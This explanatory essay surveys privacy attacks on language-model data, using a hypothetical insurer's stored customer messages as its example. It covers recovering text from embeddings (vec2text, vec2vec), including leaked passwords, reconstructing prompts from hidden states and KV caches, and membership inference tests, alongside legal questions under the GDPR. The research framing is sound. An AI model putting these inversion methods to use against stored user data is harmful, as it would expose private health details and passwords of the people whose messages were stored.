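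Hidden states reveal far more of a prompt than outputs do. Słowikowski and Majewski used hidden states to recover up to 97.5% of ten-token passages given to GPT-2, while SODA recovered less than 1% of random ten-token inputs to GPT-2 from log-probabilities. Random tokens are harder to recover, but that doesn't explain most of the gap. Someone with the hidden state at every position can recover the input one token at a time, while someone with only the model's predictions must work out all the tokens at once.

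## Whether embeddings and hidden states are as sensitive as the text

Suppose the insurer deletes its customers' messages after a year but keeps the embeddings so staff can still search old enquiries. It might then tell customers that it no longer holds their words.

Embeddings can reveal sensitive information even after a company deletes the customer messages they were made from. When an employee searches for "epilepsy", the software converts the word into an embedding and returns the customer records with the closest embeddings. Anyone who can run that search can find out which customers probably mentioned the illness. Inversion would go further and recover what each customer wrote.

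### Guess, compare and correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* how much of a text's wording an embedding can preserve. They were concerned about companies that send embeddings to an outside database service but keep the text to themselves. Earlier researchers had recovered little more than an unordered collection of words.

Their tool, vec2text, looks for the text whose embedding is closest to the stored one. If φ is the embedding model and *e* is the stored embedding, the tool searches for

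*x̂* = the text *x* that maximises cos(φ(*x*), *e*)

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so a trained model makes a first guess. The tool converts the guess into an embedding and compares it with the stored one. A second trained model then receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text. The tool repeats the comparison and correction until the new embedding stops getting closer to the stored one.

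One test sentence gave the birth date and birthplace of Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. The first guess had his name right but described an artist born in Erlangen in 1974, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right month, year and professions but the wrong day and town. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. The second and third guesses both scored 0.99, so a guess can score very high and still get details wrong.

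Most of vec2text's accuracy comes from comparing embeddings. After 50 rounds, a version that did this had recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, while one that corrected its guesses without the comparison had recovered 4.2%. When the search kept several candidates at once, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from the embeddings of GTR-base, an openly available model.

Exact recovery was much harder for longer texts. On embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002 model, vec2text recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of those of about 81 tokens. Its token F1 on the longer passages was still 84%, so it usually got most of the words.

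The researchers also tested Vec2text on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens. Other researchers had replaced the names removed from these notes with invented ones. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names, compared with 11% of the names in its first guesses. In one failed attempt, it reconstructed the surname Arntson as Arpson, which would be close enough to find a real patient in a hospital's records.

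If a thief with a copied database can use the same embedding model, he can also check a recovered text by embedding it and seeing whether the result exactly matches the stored embedding. Someone working from chatbot replies lacks this check. Morris and colleagues found no sign that different texts shared an embedding, so an exact match almost certainly means that the recovered text is the original and not merely a plausible guess.

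### Repeating the experiment

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the main tests with the published vec2text models. They recovered 94.0% of the Wikipedia passages exactly, slightly more than the original 92%, and 8.1% of the longer web passages. Because they did not retrain the tool, their results confirm what the published models can do, but not how easily someone else could build an equally good one.

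They also found that vec2text's accuracy depends heavily on the length of text it was trained on. The version trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages from ada-002. The 60.9% in the original study came from a separate version for short texts, which its developers had not released. On unfamiliar kinds of text, the results were often worse than the original study's. For example, token F1 on news articles was 36.4% instead of 51.5%.

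A test on leaked passwords was more worrying, because a password has little meaning for an embedding to represent. One version of vec2text recovered 36% of the weak passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the strong ones, although it had not been trained on passwords. The other version recovered none. A customer who pastes a password into a chat might therefore expose it through the embedding, depending on the embedding model and the inversion tool.

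Storing the embeddings less precisely made vec2text much less accurate and hardly affected search. However, vec2text had been trained only on precise embeddings, and an attacker could train a similar tool on less precise ones. Adding random noise has the same weakness, as *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) shows with a tool trained to remove the noise first.

### Commercial embeddings in 2026

The most recent test, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026), covers embedding models that companies can rent from OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company. It reports results for five kinds of text, with 800 samples of each, all 60 to 80 characters long. Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text separately for each embedding model and counted a text as recovered if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

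| Texts recovered exactly | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The customer's message about her husband's epilepsy is 73 characters long, which is within the range tested, but the 47.4% recovery rate for health-related samples may overstate a thief's chance of recovering it. Those samples were chatbot requests containing words such as "disease" or "doctor", and many probably followed common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". Her message is more personal and less predictable. The 24.5% rate for general instructions may be a better guide, but nobody has measured the rate for messages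 like hers.

Elaasar and Lopes interpret their figures cautiously. They trained each tool once and did not test whether small differences between the models were due to chance. They also did not compare vec2text with a tool that guesses common requests without using the embedding, so some of its success may come from having learned what people usually ask. This comparison matters most for the health-related instructions, because repetitive questions are the easiest to guess. The study also did not count how many names, numbers or diagnoses the tool recovered. The reconstructions of ordinary prose scored above 87 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, but a reconstruction can score high and still name the wrong illness.

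Vec2text did poorly on code, which depends on exact punctuation, but it was trained on ordinary web passages. A tool trained on code might do much better, so the weak result does not guarantee that programmers are safe.

The figures for GTR-base show how much recovery depends on the inversion tool. In 2023, vec2text recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from this model's embeddings, but in the new test it recovered 9.0%. The drop came from changes in the tool and the test, not from a safer embedding model. The original tool had trained on Wikipedia and ran up to 50 rounds of corrections with a wide search, while the new one had trained on other web pages and ran at most five rounds without the wide search. The new passages were also much shorter than the longest texts in its training, which may have lowered the rate further. A thief willing to spend more time on each message could probably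 exceed the rates in the table.

A small group could do the preparation, since training the two parts of the tool for OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. The study's most useful finding for a company deciding whether to keep embeddings is that a fairly modest effort recovered a quarter of ordinary short requests word for word.

### When the embedding model is unknown

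Vec2text needs access to the model that produced the embeddings, both to learn from examples and to check its guesses. A company might therefore hope to protect a copied database by keeping the name of its embedding model secret.

The name of the embedding model behind a search service may be easy to discover. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed that an outsider could often work out which of several known models a service used from the documents it returned, if those documents came from a public collection. This is possible because different models rank different documents as closest to the same query.

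Other methods need fewer examples. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that vec2text needed one to five million examples and describes a method that works with only a few leaked samples. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a correction model that its user trains once and then applies to other embedding models, including ones created after the training.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, considered a thief who has only embeddings and does not know which model produced them. Two models give the same text different numbers, but they may still arrange texts in similar ways. If one model places messages about epilepsy near messages about asthma and far from messages about lost luggage, another probably does too. Someone could match the two arrangements by their shapes, like two unlabelled maps of the same coast.

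Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate embeddings from the unknown model into those of a known one without needing any text embedded by both models. The translated embeddings, taken together, must be indistinguishable from the known model's real embeddings. Translating an embedding there and back must return nearly the original, and translation must roughly preserve the distances between embeddings.

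When vec2vec translated embeddings of texts like those it had learned from, the closest of 8,192 real embeddings was the correct match 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the models. For hospital records, the range was 1% to 100%, with the best results between models that shared the same underlying design.

The researchers then ran an inversion tool on translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that as many as 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the email. The reconstructions were still far from the original wording. For example, an email about an expense report that was ready for approval became a garbled sentence about an upcoming expense statement.

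However, a thief might not need the wording. The researchers also compared translated embeddings of hospital records with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. For models with different underlying designs, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one 9% to 36% of the time, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. These matches are too unreliable to establish a patient's diagnosis, but a thief could use them to choose which records to examine more closely.

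Vec2vec also needs a large collection of embeddings. It worked almost as well with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model as with a million, but with 10,000 it found the right match only 1% of the time. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. An insurer with a few thousand saved messages would probably be safe from this method, but a large company would gain little by hiding which embedding model it uses.

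### Why different prompts give different hidden states

Hidden states, like embeddings, may be as sensitive as the text they come from. Many researchers had assumed that a language model loses information about its input as it processes the text, because several of its operations can turn different numbers into the same result.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last position with probability one. Their theorem applies to transformers that read text from left to right, the standard design for chatbots. The model's operations must be smooth in a strict mathematical sense, and its vocabulary and maximum prompt length must be finite. Training must start from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and run for a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, each of which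 adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's errors.

To see why, take two different prompts *s* and *s′*, and let θ stand for all the model's weights. If **r** is the hidden state at the last position, the squared distance between the two states is

*h*(θ) = ‖**r**(*s*; θ) − **r**(*s′*; θ)‖²

The prompts collide, or give the same hidden state, only when *h*(θ) is zero. The smoothness condition makes *h* real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A point picked at random on the sheet has zero probability of lying exactly on the curve.

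To show that *h* isn't zero everywhere, it is enough to find one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. If the prompts end in different tokens, one can choose weights that make the last hidden state record the last token. If they differ earlier, one can make the last position copy information from the first place where they differ. There are finitely many possible prompts, and therefore finitely many pairs, so even all their curves together cover no area and random starting weights avoid every collision.

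The probability of a collision stays zero after any finite number of training steps, even though training moves the weights systematically. Each gradient step is an analytic function of the weights. It can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume onto a set that has none.

The proof treats the weights and hidden states as exact numbers, but computers round them, so two hidden states that differ in theory could be the same after rounding. To check for this, the researchers compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models and found no collisions. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the closest pair was 0.62 apart in the last layer, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

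von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found no collisions at full precision or after rounding hidden states to 8 bits, but found a small number after rounding them to 4 bits. He pointed out that the guarantee doesn't cover some common training practices, such as low-precision arithmetic or capping unusually large gradients. For commercial models, which often use these practices, the direct tests are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

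The theorem doesn't cover a model's output text, since many prompts can lead to the same reply. It also doesn't cover embedding models that read text in both directions, so it doesn't establish how much the insurer's saved embeddings reveal.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Only one prompt fits a given hidden state, but finding that prompt requires a separate method. Nikolaou and colleagues also developed one, called SipIt, which recovers the prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. It relies on each hidden state depending only on the tokens up to that position.

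They illustrate it with a vocabulary of three letters, a, b and c, and the prompt "ab". The first hidden state depends only on the first letter. Someone with the model's weights can run the model on "a", "b" and "c" and find that only "a" gives the observed state. The second hidden state depends on both letters, but the first is now known, so that person only needs to try "aa", "ab" and "ac". Only "ab" matches, and that is the full prompt.

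This takes at most three checks for each letter. In general, a prompt of *T* tokens from a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens takes at most

*T* × |*V*| checks

For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2, that is 20 × 50,257 checks, or about a million. Trying every possible 20-token prompt would take about 10<sup>94</sup>.

SipIt usually tries far fewer tokens than the maximum because it uses the model's weights to decide which to try first. On the smallest GPT-2, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. Ninety of the prompts were meaningful sentences and ten were random tokens. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. On Llama 3.1, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts in about nine minutes on average.

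These results require the hidden states at every position. Someone with only the last one can't check the prompt one token at a time and would have to get the whole prompt right at once. The theorem guarantees that the last state identifies the prompt, but the researchers know of no efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

Even so, someone who already knew everything in the customer's message except the illness could use the last state to check a guess, because only the correct illness would reproduce that state exactly. A single missing word is therefore much easier to recover from one leaked hidden state than a long, unknown message.

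### Which words are easiest to recover

In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski published a closer study of how recovery fails. Like SipIt, their method works through GPT-2's hidden states one position at a time. It first adjusts a list of numbers representing the unknown token until the model produces nearly the right hidden state, then chooses a real token. On ten-token passages from the web, it exactly recovered 66.9% when it considered 2,000 candidate tokens at each position, and 97.5% with a longer search and 10,000 candidates.

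SipIt is the better tool for recovering text. On 100 passages of the same kind, it recovered everything and was at least 27 times faster than the newer study's method. The newer study is more useful for understanding mistakes. Correctly recovered text reproduces the hidden states almost perfectly, but the mismatch jumps after the first wrong token and is about ten billion times larger by the end of a passage. An auditor or a thief could therefore tell whether a reconstruction was correct without seeing the original text.

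Most of the errors were in common words such as "the", "and" and "of". GPT-2 represents these words by very similar lists of numbers, so a small inaccuracy is enough to mistake one for another. Names, digits and technical terms have less similar lists and were almost always recovered correctly. In the customer's message, "epilepsy" might be easier to recover than "has".

The opposite happens with a model's outputs, from which SODA, for instance, recovered ordinary tokens more often than private ones. A tool that has to guess tends to fill gaps with common words, but one that can check each token against that token's hidden state doesn't have to guess. A reconstruction from hidden states may therefore contain everything the customer would want to hide, even if it has a few errors.

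The study covers only ten-token English passages and the smallest GPT-2 model, and it assumes access to the weights. It doesn't show how the method would perform on a long conversation with a modern chatbot.

### Splitting a model across machines

Some systems share hidden states with other parties by design. Large language models need more memory than most personal computers have, so several people or firms can each run some of the layers. The user's computer runs the first few layers and sends the resulting hidden states to another machine, which runs the next ones. Because the original text never leaves the user's computer, people sometimes regard the arrangement as private.

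Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, tested what a dishonest participant could learn. They compared the hidden states for "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with those for the same sentence with "dog" replaced by "cat". The states differed greatly at that word's position but only slightly at later positions. Although a hidden state depends on everything before it, the token at its own position has by far the most influence.

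A participant can therefore try to recover a prompt by learning which token each hidden state most resembles, and doesn't need the weights of the layers on other people's machines. With unlimited practice queries, the researchers reconstructed more than 90% of prompts' content, even when they practised on a different kind of text. With few queries and no practice texts, accuracy was typically above 50%. Hidden states from early layers revealed more than those from later ones, and a user's computer normally runs the early layers before passing on the results.

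Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that inversion also works on later layers and long prompts. From the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they reconstructed a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens, much longer than any text researchers have recovered from outputs, with a token F1 of 86.9%. This method used the model's weights, but a tool trained on examples without access to the weights reached 81.6% on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. A long prompt reconstructed with a token F1 in this range would contain hundreds of errors, so it would not establish the exact wording of a disputed instruction, but it would reveal most of what a patient had told a doctor.

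One warning concerns outside auditors. Researchers have found that hidden states can help detect false statements and backdoors, so a provider that wants to keep users' messages from an outside safety firm might give it the hidden states instead. The firm could save them and later reconstruct most of the users' words without the provider noticing.

Providers also store a KV cache, which holds numbers called keys and values for every token the model has read so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a study, KV-Cloak, which found that a provider could recover a prompt from the cache of a single layer. The provider normally has the text already, so the risk arises when it keeps the cache after deleting the text, or stores the cache on somebody else's machines.

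### Whether the law should treat vectors as text

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states are "the prompt in disguise". They say a company that stores or transmits hidden states is handling the user's exact words and should have the same data-protection duties as if it held the prompt.

They contrast this with a 2024 paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued that a language model's weights are not personal data because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. Whatever its merits, that argument concerns training data. A model's weights combine the effects of very many texts, while the hidden states for the customer's message come from that message and the instructions before it.

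The theorem alone doesn't justify the legal conclusion. An encrypted message also corresponds to only one original, but nobody can read it without the key. Because identifiability under the GDPR depends on which means are reasonably likely to be used, how hard it is to recover the text matters more than whether the information is preserved in principle.

The experiments provide that missing evidence for a complete set of hidden states from an open-weight model. Recovering a short prompt from them takes seconds or minutes on one processor. There seems to be little reason for a company that keeps these hidden states to have lighter duties than one that keeps the text. The hidden states may need more care than the customer's message, because they also contain the system prompt.

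The claim is weaker for a closed model, since a thief usually lacks its weights. But the experiments on split models show that a thief may not need the weights if he can get hidden states for his own texts. The claim is weakest for a single hidden state from the end of a long prompt, which nobody knows how to turn back into text. A regulator could reasonably treat such a hidden state as less sensitive, provided that nobody could use it to fill in one missing detail of the prompt.

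Morris and colleagues are more cautious about embeddings, which they think companies should protect as carefully as the text, "technically and perhaps legally". The evidence for treating embeddings and text equally is less complete. Vec2text's exact-match rate has ranged from zero, for one version tried on passwords, to 94% for short Wikipedia passages. The rate depends on the kind and length of text, the embedding model, how the tool was trained and how long it searches. An embedding of a long letter clearly reveals less than the letter itself.

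A rule based on these rates would still be difficult to write. The insurer can't know which of its saved messages a thief could recover, and a thief who copies the database today can try again when better tools appear. Recovering only a name or an illness can also do harm. The safer rule is to presume an embedding is personal data if the original text was, and to let a company argue otherwise for particular data it has tested.

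For the insurer, this would mean deleting the embeddings when it deletes the messages, and giving access to the database only to people who are allowed to read the messages. If a safety firm auditing the model asked for hidden states to look for a backdoor, the insurer would need the same legal basis for sharing them as for sharing the messages themselves.

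## What membership inference can and cannot prove

Suppose the insurer trains its chatbot further on old customer messages, and the customer who asked about her husband's epilepsy wants to know whether her message was included. She already has the text, so she doesn't need an inversion tool to recover it. A membership test might help, because a model usually predicts text it was trained on slightly better than other text.

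### Comparing a model with others like it

Training changes a model's weights so that the training text becomes more probable. Researchers measure this with the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over a text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token based on the ones before it. A low loss means the model predicts the text well. But any model would predict "Thank you for your help" well, whether or not it had trained on that sentence. The tester therefore has to estimate what the loss would have been if the developer had left the text out of the training data.

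Membership inference is older than language models. Wu and Cao trace it to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that someone who had a person's genome could use a database's published statistics to tell whether that genome was in it. Shokri and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning. They trained a model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records. They tested this approach on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using data that included hospital discharge records.

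Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, presented the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which researchers still use as a benchmark. The tester trains many reference models similar to the target, some with the record *x* in their training data and some without it, and calculates each one's loss on *x*. The tester fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on *x* and another to the losses of those that did not. If ℓ is the target model's own loss on *x*, the score is

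Λ(*x*) = *p*<sub>in</sub>(ℓ) ÷ *p*<sub>out</sub>(ℓ)

where *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> are the heights of the two curves at ℓ. Suppose the reference models that trained on the customer's message have an average loss of 2.8 on it, the others average 3.0, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the insurer's chatbot has a loss of 2.6, the ratio is about 4.5. A loss that low is 4.5 times as likely if the chatbot trained on her message as if it did not.

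Researchers often summarise such tests with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A test can expose a serious leak even when its AUC is close to chance. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical test that identifies one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, which gives an AUC of only about 0.51. A test with respectable average accuracy can also be useless for identifying members. When they used loss alone to judge which images were in a classifier's training data, they were right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the images with the very lowest losses were members. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate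 at a very low false positive rate, where LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier tests.

### Models that read each text once

Early membership inference tests on large language models did little better than chance. Most did not use reference models, because training even one large language model is expensive. As a result, nobody knew whether the tests were too weak or the models revealed too little about their training data.

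Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, paid for the stronger test. They trained more than 4,000 models of GPT-2's design, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web pages from a public collection called C4. The largest training sets had over 20 billion tokens. In the main experiment, each model read its training data once, as is common for large models, and had about 20 tokens of data per parameter, which a widely used rule recommends. The researchers then ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each size:

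| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA's AUC was above chance on every model but never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling their number to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2% in a trial on the 140-million-parameter model. Larger models leaked more when the researchers kept the amount of training data fixed, but they were not consistently easier or harder to test when the data grew with model size.

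The test worked better when training departed from usual practice. A 44-million-parameter model trained once on its data had an AUC of 0.620, but one trained twice on half the data had an AUC of 0.744. The AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 after ten passes over the same data. Texts used late in training were also easier to identify than those used early.

The verdict on an individual text often depended on chance, such as the random order of the training data. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, from a pool in which half the texts had been in the training data. Only 713 of the 1,000 had been, so a tester who accused the developer only in those cases would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time.

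They also tried to make the model repeat those 713 texts and could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A membership test can therefore detect that a text was in the training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it, so a positive result is poor evidence that the model contains a usable copy.

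### Models fine-tuned on small datasets

The insurer would probably fine-tune an existing model rather than train a chatbot from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a small, specialised dataset, often with several passes over the data, so each message has more influence on the result. If the original model is public, the tester can also use it as a reference that was not trained on the insurer's data.

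Fine-tuning also makes membership harder to test, because the chatbot learns words that recur throughout the dataset, such as "policyholder", and predicts them much better in every insurance message, including messages it did not train on. A few such words can dominate the average loss. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, reduced this effect by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original over many short stretches of text. Their method counts how often the fine-tuned model predicts a stretch better, regardless of how much better.

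Across 11 datasets, this raised the average AUC from 0.754 for the best earlier method to 0.839. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 14.6% of members, up from 5.2%, but still missed about 85%. These results are much stronger than those Hayes and colleagues obtained in ordinary pretraining. The test needs the log-probability of every token in the tested text from both models. A customer using the insurer's chat window would not get these, but anyone with the weights could calculate them.

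Developers can make the tests less effective. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested LiRA on classifiers of images and shopping records. On one set of images, LiRA identified 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Standard measures against overfitting, or fitting the training data too closely, cut the share identified to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images cut it to 0.5% and also made the classifier more accurate. Fine-tuning may therefore be riskier than a single pass over web pages but safer than training a small model from scratch for up to 100 passes. Because the paper did not test language models, the size of the improvement may not carry over to chatbots.

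### How a good test produces mostly false accusations

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 messages and the insurer trained its model on 100 of them. A test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. About nine in ten of those 109 flags would be wrong.

The share of correct flags, or precision, depends on the proportion π of candidates that are members:

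precision = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

A flag from this test multiplies the odds that a message was in the training data by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 10. It turns odds of 1 to 99 into 10 to 99, and even odds into 10 to 1. If the insurer had used half the messages, the same test would flag 500 members and 50 non-members, and 91% of the flags would be correct.

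The tester may not know the false positive rate either. Jebreel and Sánchez set LiRA's threshold using only the reference models, because an outsider would not know which records the target model was trained on. In one experiment they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and got an average of 0.033%. When members made up 1% of the candidates, precision averaged about 67%.

### One document or a whole collection

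The most careful measurement on a modern training run is *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers started with a 1-billion-parameter version of Ai2's OLMo 2 that had trained on 4 trillion tokens. They repeated the next stage of its training, another 50 billion tokens, in the original order but with a small number of substitutions. To choose what to insert, they sorted new documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length, source and difficulty, and picked one from each pair at random. They compared the result with Ai2's own model, which had gone through the same stage without the inserted documents.

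Inserting a previously unseen document into the training data once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training clearly leaves a trace. But this trace was a poor basis for judging a single document. The AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the basic test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Allowing for random variation within each document raised this to 8.8%. Tests without a reference model had AUCs between about 0.52 and 0.57.

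Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were an exception. The researchers caught 52% of these posts when they set a separate threshold for them. Repetition also made texts easier to catch. For scientific papers, the share caught rose from 6% after one copy to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the figures for two or more copies each come from only about 100 pairs. The model's later training as a chatbot left 89% of the average effect in place, so a developer can't count on that training to erase the evidence.

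Evidence about a collection is much stronger, because random variation between documents partly cancels out. If *d* is the average difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is roughly

*n* = (2.49 ÷ *d*)²

Banaei and colleagues measured *d* at 0.71, which means the test needs 13 pairs. With a weaker reference, the public version of the model from before this stage, it needed 87 pairs.

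The comparison documents must be of the same kind as the suspected ones. Training on scientific papers also raised the probability the model assigned to scientific papers the researchers had never inserted. This increase was larger than the further increase from inserting a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 papers the model had never trained on with StackExchange posts, they wrongly concluded more than 99.9% of the time that the papers were in the training data. Testing more papers would not have corrected the mistake.

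### The dispute over evidence

Some impressive benchmark results came from a similar mistake. Researchers often took texts from before a model's training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts how Das and colleagues got a high AUC on such data with a classifier that never queried the model. An article about an event in 2023 can't have been in data collected in 2022, so its date alone is enough to identify it as a non-member. Duan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing texts from the same source, and their tests barely beat chance on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

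Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better benchmarks would not solve the problem. To accuse a company fairly, the owner of a text must show that the test would rarely flag the text if the company had not trained on it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the company's model many times without the text, and an outsider has neither the training data nor the money to do so. The owner could instead run the test on other texts the model never saw, but this only measures how often it wrongly flags those texts, which may differ from the owner's in ways that affect the result.

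They illustrate the difficulty with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and a company then trained a model without any text from her books. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. A test that compared the published book with an otherwise identical Leo Osborne version would wrongly indicate that the company had used the book.

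This is a strong objection to testing a single ordinary text on a closed model, but it is weaker when the developer has published how it trained the model. Banaei and colleagues found that a second Ai2 model, trained on the same data in a different order, was almost as good a reference as their exact comparison. If the developer has also published the data, a lookup tool such as OLMoTrace makes the statistical test unnecessary. Outsiders therefore have the most trouble measuring the false positive rate for closed models, which they have the most reason to test.

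Membership inference can also flag a record that was not in the training data because a near-copy was. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on news articles, many of which appear on several sites with small changes. When the training data contained a near-copy of an article but not the article itself, LiRA still flagged the article 99.7% of the time, at a threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 1%. When they removed the closest copies and retrained the model, less similar versions still caused false flags more than 90% of the time. Paraphrases caused far fewer false flags.

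A company accused of training on someone's data could challenge a positive membership inference test by showing that the test also flags similar records the company never used. Rezaei and Liu (2022) describe an auditor facing this rebuttal before a judge in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. How much the rebuttal damages the case depends on the claim. A near-copy of a news article still contains most of the author's words, so the publisher may only have to argue about where the company got them. But two patients' hospital notes can be nearly identical if a doctor used the same template, and a test that flags one patient's note because the model was trained on the other's has identified the wrong person.

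A company could also avoid detection by rewriting texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) had other language models paraphrase the training data and then ran nine membership tests. The tests became much less accurate, although the model still learned the content. Ertan and colleagues conclude that such tests aren't enough evidence on their own in a copyright case. They note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 ruling on the use of books for training, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

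### Stronger forms of proof

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, all of which avoid having to retrain the model. The simplest is a planted marker. A publisher draws up a list of, say, 1,000 meaningless strings, picks one at random and hides it in an article's web page. Later the publisher measures the model's loss on every string in the list. If the model never trained on the marker, the random choice can't have influenced it, so the chosen string is no more likely than any other to be among the ten with the lowest losses. The chance of that is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, for the best *k* places in a list of *N* strings,

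false positive rate ≤ *k* ÷ *N*

A positive result shows that the developer used some copy of the marked page, but that copy may have come from a site that had copied the publisher's page. A developer that stripped hidden text from web pages would remove the marker, and the publisher would learn nothing.

A watermark spreads the signal through the text itself, for example by favouring certain words chosen at random. *LexiMark* (2025) instead replaces selected hard-to-predict words with synonyms. When researchers fine-tuned a model on text marked this way, as few as six member and six non-member records were enough for a statistically significant result. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) gives a likelihood ratio of 73 to 1 for one kind of planted signal, which would raise a 1% suspicion to about 42% and an even chance to almost 99%. That figure comes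 from simulated trials, so real models may give weaker evidence. Markers and watermarks also have to be added before the company collects the text, so it is too late to add them to most existing books or to the customer's message.

Verbatim extraction can provide evidence that a model trained on a text, even if the text is unmarked. If a short prompt makes a model continue a newspaper article word for word for several sentences, coincidence is very unlikely, because the article could have continued in so many other ways. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Newspapers and authors have used this kind of evidence in lawsuits. But models can't repeat most of what they train on, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the developer didn't use the text. The model may also have learned a famous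 passage from somebody else's quotation rather than the original.

Whole-dataset tests are more contentious. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), by Maini and colleagues, combines the scores from many weak membership tests and compares a suspected dataset with similar data the developer can't have used. With 1,000 texts, the method could tell a 12-billion-parameter model's training data from data its developers had held back. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) likewise found that the tests improved as they combined more text. Zhang and colleagues object that an outsider can rarely find a fair comparison set. A newspaper's unpublished drafts, for example, are less polished than its articles, and nobody else has quoted them.

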